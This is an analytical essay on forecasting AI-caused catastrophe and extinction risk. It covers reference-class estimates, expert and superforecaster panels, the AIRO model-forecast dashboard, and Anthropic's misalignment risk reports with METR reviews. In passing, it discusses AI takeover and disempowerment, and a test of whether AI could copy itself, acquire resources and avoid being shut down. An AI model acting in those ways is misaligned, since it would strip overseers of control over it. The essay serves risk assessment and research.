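The species class starts with the effect of humans on other animals. About half of all megafauna species died out after humans arrived. But humans may be exceptional, since the other seven great ape species have caused no known extinctions. Freitas-Groff therefore also divided the figure by eight, which gives about 6 percent, and by the roughly 450 primate species, which gives 0.1 percent. He also included invasive mammals that wiped out island birds.

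He counted about ten categories of invention that people might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so the formula for events that have never happened gives a 1/22 chance, or 4.5 percent, that the next one will. He suggested treating this as an upper bound because it ignores everything else known about human survival.

The estimate for the AI class extrapolates from deaths in the incident database to an incident that kills eight billion people. Freitas-Groff fitted twelve curves to the data, and none passed a goodness-of-fit test. He called the result tenuous. Its per-event risk is also lower than its ten-year risk, which makes no sense if both describe the same danger.

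He gave most weight to the species class, then to other extinction threats, and far less to the rest. He also reduced the weight of estimates that largely duplicated each other. The weights were judgment calls, and he invited readers to change them in his spreadsheet.

The type of average matters even more. An ordinary weighted mean gives 3.75 percent over fifty years, while a geometric mean, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, gives 0.03 percent. The ordinary mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, while low estimates affect the geometric mean much more. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff winsorised the estimates, replacing zeros and ones with the next most extreme value in the class. In the AI class, nine of the twelve curves gave a chance of zero. Replacing those zeros more than doubles even the ordinary average, from 0.0014 to 0.0032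 percent a year.

His headline range for extinction was 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means of 0.03 to 4 percent. For takeover, it was 5 to 60 percent, with means of 16 to 26 percent. The takeover estimates are higher partly because humans, governments and companies have all captured large shares of the world's resources, while no invention has caused human extinction.

In the summary, Freitas-Groff gave the extinction range as the risk "by 2070", but the range covers the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives. If it arrives in 2040, that period ends in 2090. The 2070 date would be roughly right only if superhuman AI had already arrived when he wrote, 47 years before 2070.

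### Rates and one-off chances in the same average

Some of these classes give a state risk and others a step risk. For wartime biological attacks, Freitas-Groff used a chance of about 1 in 11,500 that an attack would kill everyone. He counted six attacks in two hundred years, which makes the annual risk about 1 in 380,000. If AGI is sure to arrive and brings its danger all at once, the chance per attack is the better comparison. He made the same point about extinction threats in general, writing that the more front-loaded the risk from AGI is, the more one should prefer the per-event measure. For those threats, the per-event figure is about 110 times the ten-year figure.

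The table shows the timing assumption behind each class's estimate. With a small constant hazard, the fifty-year risk should be almost exactly five times the ten-year risk, as it is for AI incidents and other extinction threats, because Freitas-Groff multiplied an annual rate by the number of years. Product defects have the same risk in both columns because records of car recalls and drug safety problems show that nearly all defects are discovered within ten years. Inventions have almost the same risk in both because the formula uses the number of inventions but not how many years each has existed.

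The species class was harder to apply to AGI, because the megafauna extinctions were spread over tens of thousands of years and AGI would presumably act much faster than Stone Age hunters. Freitas-Groff considered two possibilities. If AGI moved no faster than a biological species, it would cause roughly no extinctions in its first decade. If its pace depended instead on computation, it might act much sooner. He used a forecast of computing power to estimate the chance that AI would perform as many computations as all the humans who lived before the megafauna died out, and got about 25 percent within ten years and 100 percent within fifty. The ratio of about four between the two columns therefore comes entirely from the computing forecast.

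Averaging the classes also averages these assumptions. A risk of 1.04 percent in ten years and 3.75 percent in fifty implies a hazard of about 0.105 percent a year in the first decade and 0.07 percent a year after that. This drop of a third is a by-product of the weights, not of any argument that AGI would become less dangerous after ten years. Putting all the weight on product defects would place the whole risk in the first decade, while putting it all on AI incidents would give a constant rate.

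The extinction estimate also depends on the number of AI systems. Freitas-Groff found that it is ten to a hundred times higher if every AI company, patent or publication counts as a system that adds its own constant risk than if superhuman AI is a single invention. On the first assumption, the total annual risk would rise as people deployed more systems.

### Whether AI extinction has a reference class

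Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates as a basis for policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that extinction from AI has no reference class because nothing like it has happened before. They call the difference from other events "a matter of degree, not kind". Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one, and past car accidents are good enough for insurers, whose estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on the data they use. Wars and political crises are harder to predict, and AI extinction is harder still. In their view, we can't use animal extinctions and industrial accidents to predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

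They point out that asteroids are different. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones that nobody has observed. Freitas-Groff attempted the same kind of extrapolation with curves for AI incidents, but without any physics to support it, and the failure of those curves is good evidence for this objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned that governments might restrict people's freedom based on forecast probabilities that no one can justify. They don't object to such forecasting as an academic activity, or in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events.

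But ignoring reference classes doesn't avoid the problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it also affects probabilities understood as personal degrees of belief. Someone who gives AI a ten percent chance of causing extinction, or no chance, has usually compared AI with something, even if they haven't said what.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, made a similar argument in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), her reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argued that everyone relies on some model of the future. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asked by how much. Nuclear escalation has no good reference class either, because countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, but governments still have to judge how likely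 it is.

An error in one of Hickman's examples shows why it helps to write the numbers down. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1 percent chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's starting figure. The skeptic would have to change at least one of the three numbers.

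Freitas-Groff also anticipated the complaint that each side will choose the reference class that suits it. He replied that the exercise at least shows what a forecaster must believe to reach a given number. Among his classes, only the megafauna extinctions gave a risk of extinction well above 50%, so a forecaster who puts the risk that high needs a reason to think AGI will treat humans as humans treated mammoths, or an argument that doesn't rely on history.

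That is a good defense of using a weak prior for the size of the risk, provided people are willing to revise it. It helps much less with the timing. Product defects are the only class with data on how soon trouble follows a new invention, and Freitas-Groff considered that class perhaps the second least informative.

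## Expert panels asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100

Forecasters who give probabilities for several deadlines also show when they expect the danger. For example, someone who gives 4 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100 thinks most of this century's risk comes before 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked two panels, one in 2022 and one in 2026, for the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Both surveys defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

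### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two numbers are probably swapped. Only 30 AI experts answered the question about a catastrophe, and 29 answered the one about extinction.

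The tournament had four stages, in which participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams. The institute offered prizes for good written reasons. Because some answers could not be checked for decades, it used *reciprocal scoring* to reward accuracy on questions with deadlines after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest.

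Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about a distant question, but it rewards knowing what other people believe. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

### From three probabilities to three rates

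The median superforecaster gave an AI catastrophe a 0.01 percent chance by 2030, 0.73 percent by 2050 and 2.13 percent by 2100. Getting an average hazard rate for 2031–2050 from these numbers takes three steps, if each deadline means the end of the year:

1. Turn the probabilities into chances of survival. The chance of no AI catastrophe is 99.99 percent by 2030 and 99.27 percent by 2050.
2. Find the risk for people who reach the start of the interval. The difference is 0.72 percentage points, and dividing by 99.99 percent leaves it at 0.72 percent.
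3. Convert this to a cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − 0.0072), which is about 0.0072, and divide by twenty years. The rate is 0.036 percent a year.

The average annual rate between two deadlines is ln(S₁/S₂) divided by the number of years between them, where S₁ and S₂ are the chances of surviving to the first and second deadlines. With probabilities this small, subtracting one from the other and dividing by the number of years gives almost the same answer. The formula matters more for the AI experts, whose estimate rose from 5 percent by 2050 to 12 percent by 2100. Subtraction gives 0.14 percent a year, and the formula gives 0.15.

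The table applies this to four sets of medians from the tournament. The first interval starts at the end of October 2022 and lasts about 8.2 years.

| Cause and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Rate per year to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
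| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Natural causes, superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0003% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |

Neither group described a constant risk. The superforecasters' rate for AI is about thirty times higher after 2030 than before it, and the AI experts' rate rises almost sixfold. Both rates then ease. The superforecasters hardly expected dangerous AI this decade, and gave only a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed.

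The bottom two rows help in judging how much of this to believe. Nuclear weapons already existed in 2022 and could go off in any year, so one would expect a fairly steady yearly risk, and the superforecasters' medians imply one. The risk from asteroids and volcanoes should be steadier still, but the medians imply that the yearly risk from natural causes doubles after 2030. That is hard to explain except as noise in people's answers to questions about very small probabilities. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), the institute's research director acknowledged that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

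Even if noise can double a rate, a thirtyfold rise is good evidence that superforecasters expected the danger from AI to grow. The drop from 0.036 to 0.028 percent after 2050 is only weak evidence that they expected it to shrink later. The sixteen superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores show no such drop. Their medians of 0.001, 0.46 and 1.82 percent imply a rate of 0.023 percent a year before 2050 and 0.028 percent after it. The five top-scoring AI experts also had a higher rate after 2050 than before, though five is a very small sample.

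How the risk changes over time also depends on the event. For extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000, the superforecasters' medians were 0.0001 percent by 2030, 0.03 percent by 2050 and 0.38 percent by 2100. Their rate for 2051–2100 is nearly five times the rate for 2031–2050, so they expected the danger of extinction to keep growing after the danger of a lesser catastrophe had levelled off. A possible reason is that killing everyone might take much more capable AI than killing a tenth of humanity. In their teams' arguments, forecasters doubted that AI would devote resources to hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places.

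After the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate the chance of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. The median estimate among 78 superforecasters was 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. Among 23 AI experts, the medians were 6 and 7 percent. The experts seem to put most of the risk through 2200 before 2100, while the superforecasters seem to put two-thirds of it after.

Hadshar reads these answers as forecasts of extinction by AI, and concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their 2100 estimate of 0.225 percent if AGI arrives. But the follow-up question, as she quotes it, was about "the probability of human extinction", without specifying a cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1 percent before they were asked to assume AGI. They may have thought AGI would make little difference, and some of the risk they added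 for the following century may have been unrelated to AI.

### The 2026 panel

The institute's current forecasts come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. The panel began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about major risks. The institute's summary doesn't give the number of respondents.

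The experts' medians for an AI catastrophe were 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. (Its automated forecasts, made by AI models, were higher for all three dates.) About 4.6 years remained until the end of 2030, so the three average rates are:

- to 2030: 0.0030 ÷ 4.6, or about 0.07 percent a year;
- 2031–2050: ln(0.997/0.98) ÷ 20, or about 0.09 percent a year;
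- 2051–2100: ln(0.98/0.95) ÷ 50, or about 0.06 percent a year.

This is very close to a constant hazard. A steady risk of 0.069 percent a year, or 6.6 percent per century, would give 0.3 percent by 2030, 1.7 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. A superforecaster who assumed a constant hazard in 2022 and gave 2.13 percent by 2100 would have given 0.22 percent by 2030, more than twenty times the actual median.

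The experts of 2026 were also less worried about the long run than the AI experts of 2022, whose medians for 2050 and 2100 were more than twice as high. But their near-term estimate implies a higher risk per year. The 2022 experts gave 0.35 percent for the eight years to the end of 2030, and the 2026 experts gave nearly as much for the remaining four and a half years. The lower long-run medians don't show that experts became less worried about 2100, because the two panels were made up of different people and the tournament's thirty AI experts may have been an unusually worried group.

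The panel also answered under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Rate per year to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.017% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
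| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The Forecasting Research Institute puts the risk in the rapid-progress scenario at roughly five times the risk in the slow one. That ratio is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 it is more than twelve. Rapid progress raises the total risk and also puts a larger share of it in the early years. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

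With rapid progress, the rate of risk after 2050 is about half the earlier rate, which is some evidence that the risk is front-loaded. But a pure step risk would fall much further. If all the danger came from the transition to AI that outperforms everyone, and that transition ended by 2030, the risk from 2051 to 2100 should be close to zero. The median expert's answers imply about 5 percent. Experts who answered this way must expect the danger either to last as long as the technology does or to arrive with some later advance.

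Some participants thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If such measures work, the hazard should fall over time even as AI becomes more capable.

The summary gives only the experts' medians for the catastrophe question, but it gives both groups' medians for a smaller event, an AI-driven disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters' median was 70 percent by 2050, and the experts' was 62 percent. Both groups thought that if the disaster happened, there was a one in four chance it would be by 2031 and an even chance it would be by 2035. If that condition means happening by 2050, the experts were giving about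 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. Their implied rate is 3 percent a year to the end of 2031, 5 percent for the next four years and 4 percent after that. The rate is again fairly flat, but people will be able to check these forecasts soon.

All these forecasts depend on how fast people expect AI to improve, and panels have underestimated that pace. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. However, on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

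Experts who misjudge the pace of AI can still be right about its dangers. But if progress continues to be faster than the panel expected, the rapid row of the table is a better guide to these experts' beliefs than the middle row, and the hazard is no longer nearly constant.

### What the medians can hide

The experts' three medians may not describe any actual expert. The institute took the middle answer separately for each deadline, and a different person can be in the middle each time. Here is an imaginary panel of three whose medians match those of the real one:

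| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ben | 0.3% | 2% | 2% |
| Carla | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Median | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Anna thinks the danger will be over by the end of 2030. Ben thinks it will last until 2050, and Carla thinks it won't start before 2050. The medians of their estimates imply a nearly constant hazard through 2100, which all three would reject.

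The remedy is to calculate the rates for each person first and then take the median. The institute used a similar method to estimate AI's share of all catastrophic risk. It calculated the share for each respondent and took the median, which was 67 percent with rapid progress and roughly 30 percent with slow progress. Doing the same for the rates would show whether the flat profile appears in individual experts' answers or only in the panel's medians.

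Rounding also affects the rates, because people tend to answer with numbers like 1, 2, 5 and 10. If the median for 2100 had been 4 percent instead of 5, the rate after 2050 would have been 0.04 percent a year, and the hazard would seem to halve after 2050. If the median had been 6 percent, the rate would have been 0.08 percent a year, and the hazard would seem to stay about the same. Each of these medians is only one percentage point away from the actual one.

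Even a single careful forecaster's answers give only the average rate over each interval. The 2026 experts put about 1.7 percent on the twenty years from 2031 to 2050. That could mean 0.09 percent in every year, or 0.86 percent a year in 2040 and 2041 and nothing in the other eighteen years, since both produce the same answers for all three deadlines.

A peak of that kind is quite plausible. The institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) gives the same panel's median date for AGI as 2050, where one interval ends and the next begins. Experts who expected the danger to come with AGI but were unsure of the date would spread the risk over both intervals, making it look steady. More deadlines would help locate a peak that everyone expects at the same time, but not one whose date is uncertain, because a forecaster who doesn't know when the dangerous years will come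 has to give every possible year a share of the risk. To distinguish a steady risk from a peak with an uncertain date, researchers would have to ask the panel about the risk in the first few years after AGI, whenever it arrives.

### Forecasts for the next thousand years

In the 2023 collaboration between people worried about AI and skeptics, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Their estimates for a broader set of bad outcomes over a thousand years were close, at 40 and 30 percent. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that this set included cases where AI at least halves the human population and causes a large drop in well-being. Karger concluded that both groups were concerned about AI but disagreed strongly about when it would become dangerous.

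The concerned group's two medians imply that the hazard falls steeply after this century. Almost anything that counts as extinction or collapse also counts as one of the broader outcomes, so someone who held both medians would put at least 20 of the 40 percentage points before 2100 and at most 20 in the following nine centuries. The hazard would then be at least 0.29 percent a year until 2100 and at most 0.03 percent a year after that, a fall of about nine-tenths or more.

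The skeptics' other answers suggest that timing explains a large part of the difference between their two medians, though they could also have expected milder disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the skeptics spread their risk more evenly over the thousand years. They still gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88 percent. But they thought it would take centuries longer for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world. The two groups would therefore disagree just as much about a window that opened when such AI arrived, because the skeptics would expect the first ten years to be fairly safe, while the concerned group would consider them some of the most dangerous.

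Besides their disagreement about timing, the institute found that the groups had different views on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for advanced AI, and how well society would respond. A skeptic who changed their mind only about the speed of progress would still have had reasons to give a low estimate of the risk.

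The medians also don't represent experts or superforecasters in general. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the concerned participants. The long discussion barely changed their forecasts. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain that the participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and most change each side's mind about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1 percent chance and said that it would raise their estimate for 2100 from 0.1 to 1 percent. But by the institute's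 calculation, one of the top questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups on average. People can agree on nearly everything that will happen by 2030 and still disagree widely about 2100, so a panel's good record on 2030 will be weak support for its 2100 forecasts.

### Surveys with a single deadline

Two recent surveys gave much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

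That median is five times the expert panel's 5 percent for the same deadline, but much of the difference may arise because the attendees were asked about permanent disempowerment, which doesn't require anyone to die. One attendee put extinction below 10 percent and still saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another wouldn't count a future without humans in charge as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Most attendees had also already decided that these risks were worth devoting their careers to, so a high median is unsurprising.

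A 25 percent risk spread evenly from February 2026 to the end of 2100 is about 0.38 percent a year, or 32 percent per century. The attendees probably didn't assume an even spread, since their median date for AGI was 2033, but we can't tell from a single deadline how they divided the risk between the 2030s and the 2090s. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, though the correlation was weak. It has at least two possible explanations. An earlier AGI might leave less time to prepare, or it might simply leave more dangerous years before 2100.

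The other survey covers only five years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In this method, people answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. The panel was broader than the summit's. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk managers from banks and other large companies, government policymakers, staff of national AI safety institutes and university researchers.

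The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. They estimated that if organizations and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4). Even with cost-effective precautions, the estimates stayed above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

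For comparison, the institute's experts gave 0.3 percent by 2030. But in the Delphi study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like privacy or democracy. A million deaths is about one person in eight thousand, while the institute's threshold is one in ten. A $100 billion loss could also happen several times in a decade, so the Delphi figures are of little use for estimating the risk of a disaster that can happen only once.

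The institute's smaller event makes a fairer comparison, because it has the same financial threshold and a much lower death threshold. The institute's experts gave that event about a 16 percent chance by 2031, counting AI of every kind. The Delphi experts gave 21.5 percent to a single category of risk, so they seem to have been more pessimistic. Adding the 24 figures would not give a valid total, because the categories overlap. For example, AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

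The question format may have raised the estimates. For each risk, the Delphi experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A respondent who had no idea and split the probability equally would have given catastrophe 20 percent. The study also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarize expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10 percent.

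## A dashboard that repeats its forecasts as AI changes

Surveys of experts take months to run, and AI can change a lot between surveys. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which large language models forecast catastrophes every week. The forecasts cover rolling windows of six and twelve months as well as fixed deadlines as late as 2100.

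### How AIRO works

AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one number. It takes only one model per family. At launch, the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, so one company can have more than one family.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The main questions are about a global catastrophe, either from any cause or with AI as the proximate cause. The models also forecast the chance that AI disempowers humanity, and the harm from cyber incidents, misaligned AI and epidemics caused by people. These smaller harms can be measured in deaths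 or in equivalent illness or economic damage, with $220 billion, for example, treated as equivalent to 100,000 deaths.

The dashboard's headline number is the unweighted median of the four forecasts, or the average of the middle two. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 6 percent and a range from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). Since the middle two average 6 percent and neither can be above 7.5, both must be at least 4.5. Three of the models therefore gave forecasts between 4.5 and 7.5 percent, while Opus 5 was far lower and close to the human experts' 2 percent.

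Because there are only four models, replacing one can move the median a long way. If a new model that agreed with Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the forecast for 2050 would drop from 6 percent to between 3 and 3.75 percent, even if the danger had not changed. A trend on the dashboard could therefore come from a change of models, unless the same models made the forecasts at both ends of it.

### The forecasts of September 10, 2026

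The table gives the median forecasts from launch, with average annual rates calculated in the same way as for the expert panels.

| Period | AI-caused catastrophe by end of period | Rate per year | Catastrophe from any cause by end of period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First twelve months | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| From then to the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% | 1.1% | 0.32% |
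| 2031–2050 | 6% | 0.29% | 8.5% | 0.39% |
| 2051–2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% | 19% | 0.24% |

In the models' forecasts, the risk rate for AI rises about fourteenfold after the first year, doubles again after 2030 and halves after 2050. About half of their forecast risk through 2100 falls before 2051, less than a third of the way through the period. The human experts' medians implied a nearly constant rate.

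A constant rate fits these forecasts badly. To reach 12.3 percent by the end of 2100, the risk would have to be about 0.18 percent a year, or 16 percent per century. That annual rate is about eighteen times what the models forecast for the first year. It would also put the risk at 0.76 percent by the end of 2030, which is higher than forecast, and 4.2 percent by the end of 2050, which is lower. Extrapolating from the first year's 0.01 percent fits just as badly, giving only 0.74 percent by 2100.

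The jump after the first year may be partly an artifact, though, because the models may give numbers that are too low when the period is short. Subtracting the AI rates from the rates for all causes leaves about 0.03 percent a year for everything else in the first twelve months, 0.18 percent from then to 2030, and 0.10 percent after that. These figures are rough, because differences between medians need not match any one model's answers. Still, it is hard to see why nuclear war, natural pandemics and the rest should become six times as dangerous in late 2027. Some of the increase could come from events that start within the twelve months but take longer to kill a tenth of humanity, and some from pandemics that AI helps people to cause. If short periods also made the first-year AI forecast six times too low, the corrected figure would be about 0.06 percent, and the rate would a little more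 than double after the first year.

A dashboard that shows both a rolling twelve-month forecast and a forecast for 2030 can be used to check whether the models are consistent. If a year passes safely and nothing important changes, the twelve-month forecast should rise from 0.01 percent to about 0.14 percent by September 2027, or somewhat less if the risk is still increasing towards 2030. The 2030 forecast should barely move, from 0.47 to 0.46 percent, because the models assigned so little risk to the year that passed. If they had assigned a constant rate of risk through 2030, it would fall to 0.36 percent. If the twelve-month forecast is still 0.01 percent and the 2030 forecast is 0.46 percent, the models will have moved the same risk into fewer remaining years.

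Sliding a twelve-month window forward by a week barely changes the forecast by itself, so a sudden weekly change must come from news, a different set of models, or randomness in the models' answers.

### What the models expect if AI improves faster

AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on progress in AI. Each model forecasts the highest ECI score that any AI will have six months later, then forecasts the risk again assuming a higher or lower score than expected. In September, the median forecast for March 10, 2027 was a score of 176. When each model assumed a score that it had given a one in four chance of being exceeded (its 75th percentile), the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the ensemble. That factor would raise the headline forecast from 0.47 to about 0.67 percent.

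A consistent forecaster's ordinary forecast is an average over all the scores that might occur, so a higher risk in some cases requires a lower risk in others. If the faster half of outcomes for AI progress multiplied the risk by 1.42, the slower half would have to multiply it by 0.58. The risk by 2030 would then be more than twice as high after a fast half-year as after a slow one.

Nobody has measured this effect, because there are no catastrophes to compare at different levels of capability. The 1.42 comes entirely from the models' answers to a hypothetical question. Their training data presumably includes many arguments that faster progress is more dangerous, and their answers may repeat those arguments.

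Even an accurate factor wouldn't show that a higher score causes the extra risk. A surprisingly high score in March might mean that AI had begun to speed up its own development, or that companies had cut back on safety testing to release models sooner. Either could raise the risk independently of the score, so a policy that kept the score down might reduce the risk by much more or much less than the factor suggests.

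The human experts' estimate of the risk by 2030 more than tripled in their rapid-progress scenario, but that scenario assumed AI that matches the best humans, a much bigger change than six months of strong progress. Fast progress may also be more likely than the models' forecasts imply, because most forecasters have underestimated it. The main exceptions in Todd's comparison were the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. If the models rely on the slower forecasts, the score they put at the 75th percentile could turn out to be quite ordinary.

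### Why the current risk is low

A forecast of 0.01 percent for the coming year raises the question of what is keeping the risk down. Anthropic's report on its own models, covering February to July 2026, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In an October review for METR, which tests AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than their alignment training or safeguards (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though the reviewers say nothing was redacted and their conclusions didn't change.

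Whether the low risk can be extrapolated depends heavily on why it is low. For AI to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, a model must be capable of it, must act in a way that would lead to it, and must get past the safeguards. Suppose that in a given year these have chances of 0.1 percent, 20 percent and 50 percent, each given the ones before. The risk is then 0.01 percent. If models became certain to have the capability and nothing else changed, the risk would be 10 percent a year, a thousand times higher. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a very low rate can depend on a single factor that AI companies are working hard to change. If strong safeguards were the main reason for the low risk, it would be more reasonable to carry the rate forward for as long as they kept working.

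Some evidence suggests that the limits are already weakening. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Its rating for the risk from automated AI research stayed at "low", but the company was less confident in it because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. METR had much more access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

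These ratings cover only one company and cannot be turned into a hazard rate, but they suggest that the rate could change quickly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become able to overpower humanity.

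On that view, a forecast of 0.01 percent for a whole year looks very confident. Paul Christiano's estimate of about ten percent for an AI takeover in the coming year is a thousand times higher. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but it seems very unlikely that the definitions explain the whole difference.

### How well language models forecast

The main evidence in AIRO's favor comes from ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasters. Some of its questions concern regularly published data, such as share prices, and others come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101.

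By July 2026, several AI systems had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a p-value of 0.41 in a test of the hypothesis that the best system, made by Cassi AI, is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. This result is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it. The superforecasters' answers also date from 2024, so the comparison requires statistical extrapolation. Cassi's system was built for forecasting, uses several models and its own search methods, and is not one of AIRO's four.

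AIRO shares some features that work well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, found that 86 percent of the winning bots in a fall 2025 tournament combined several forecasts. The review also cites research in which searching repeatedly, as AIRO's models can, did better than searching once.

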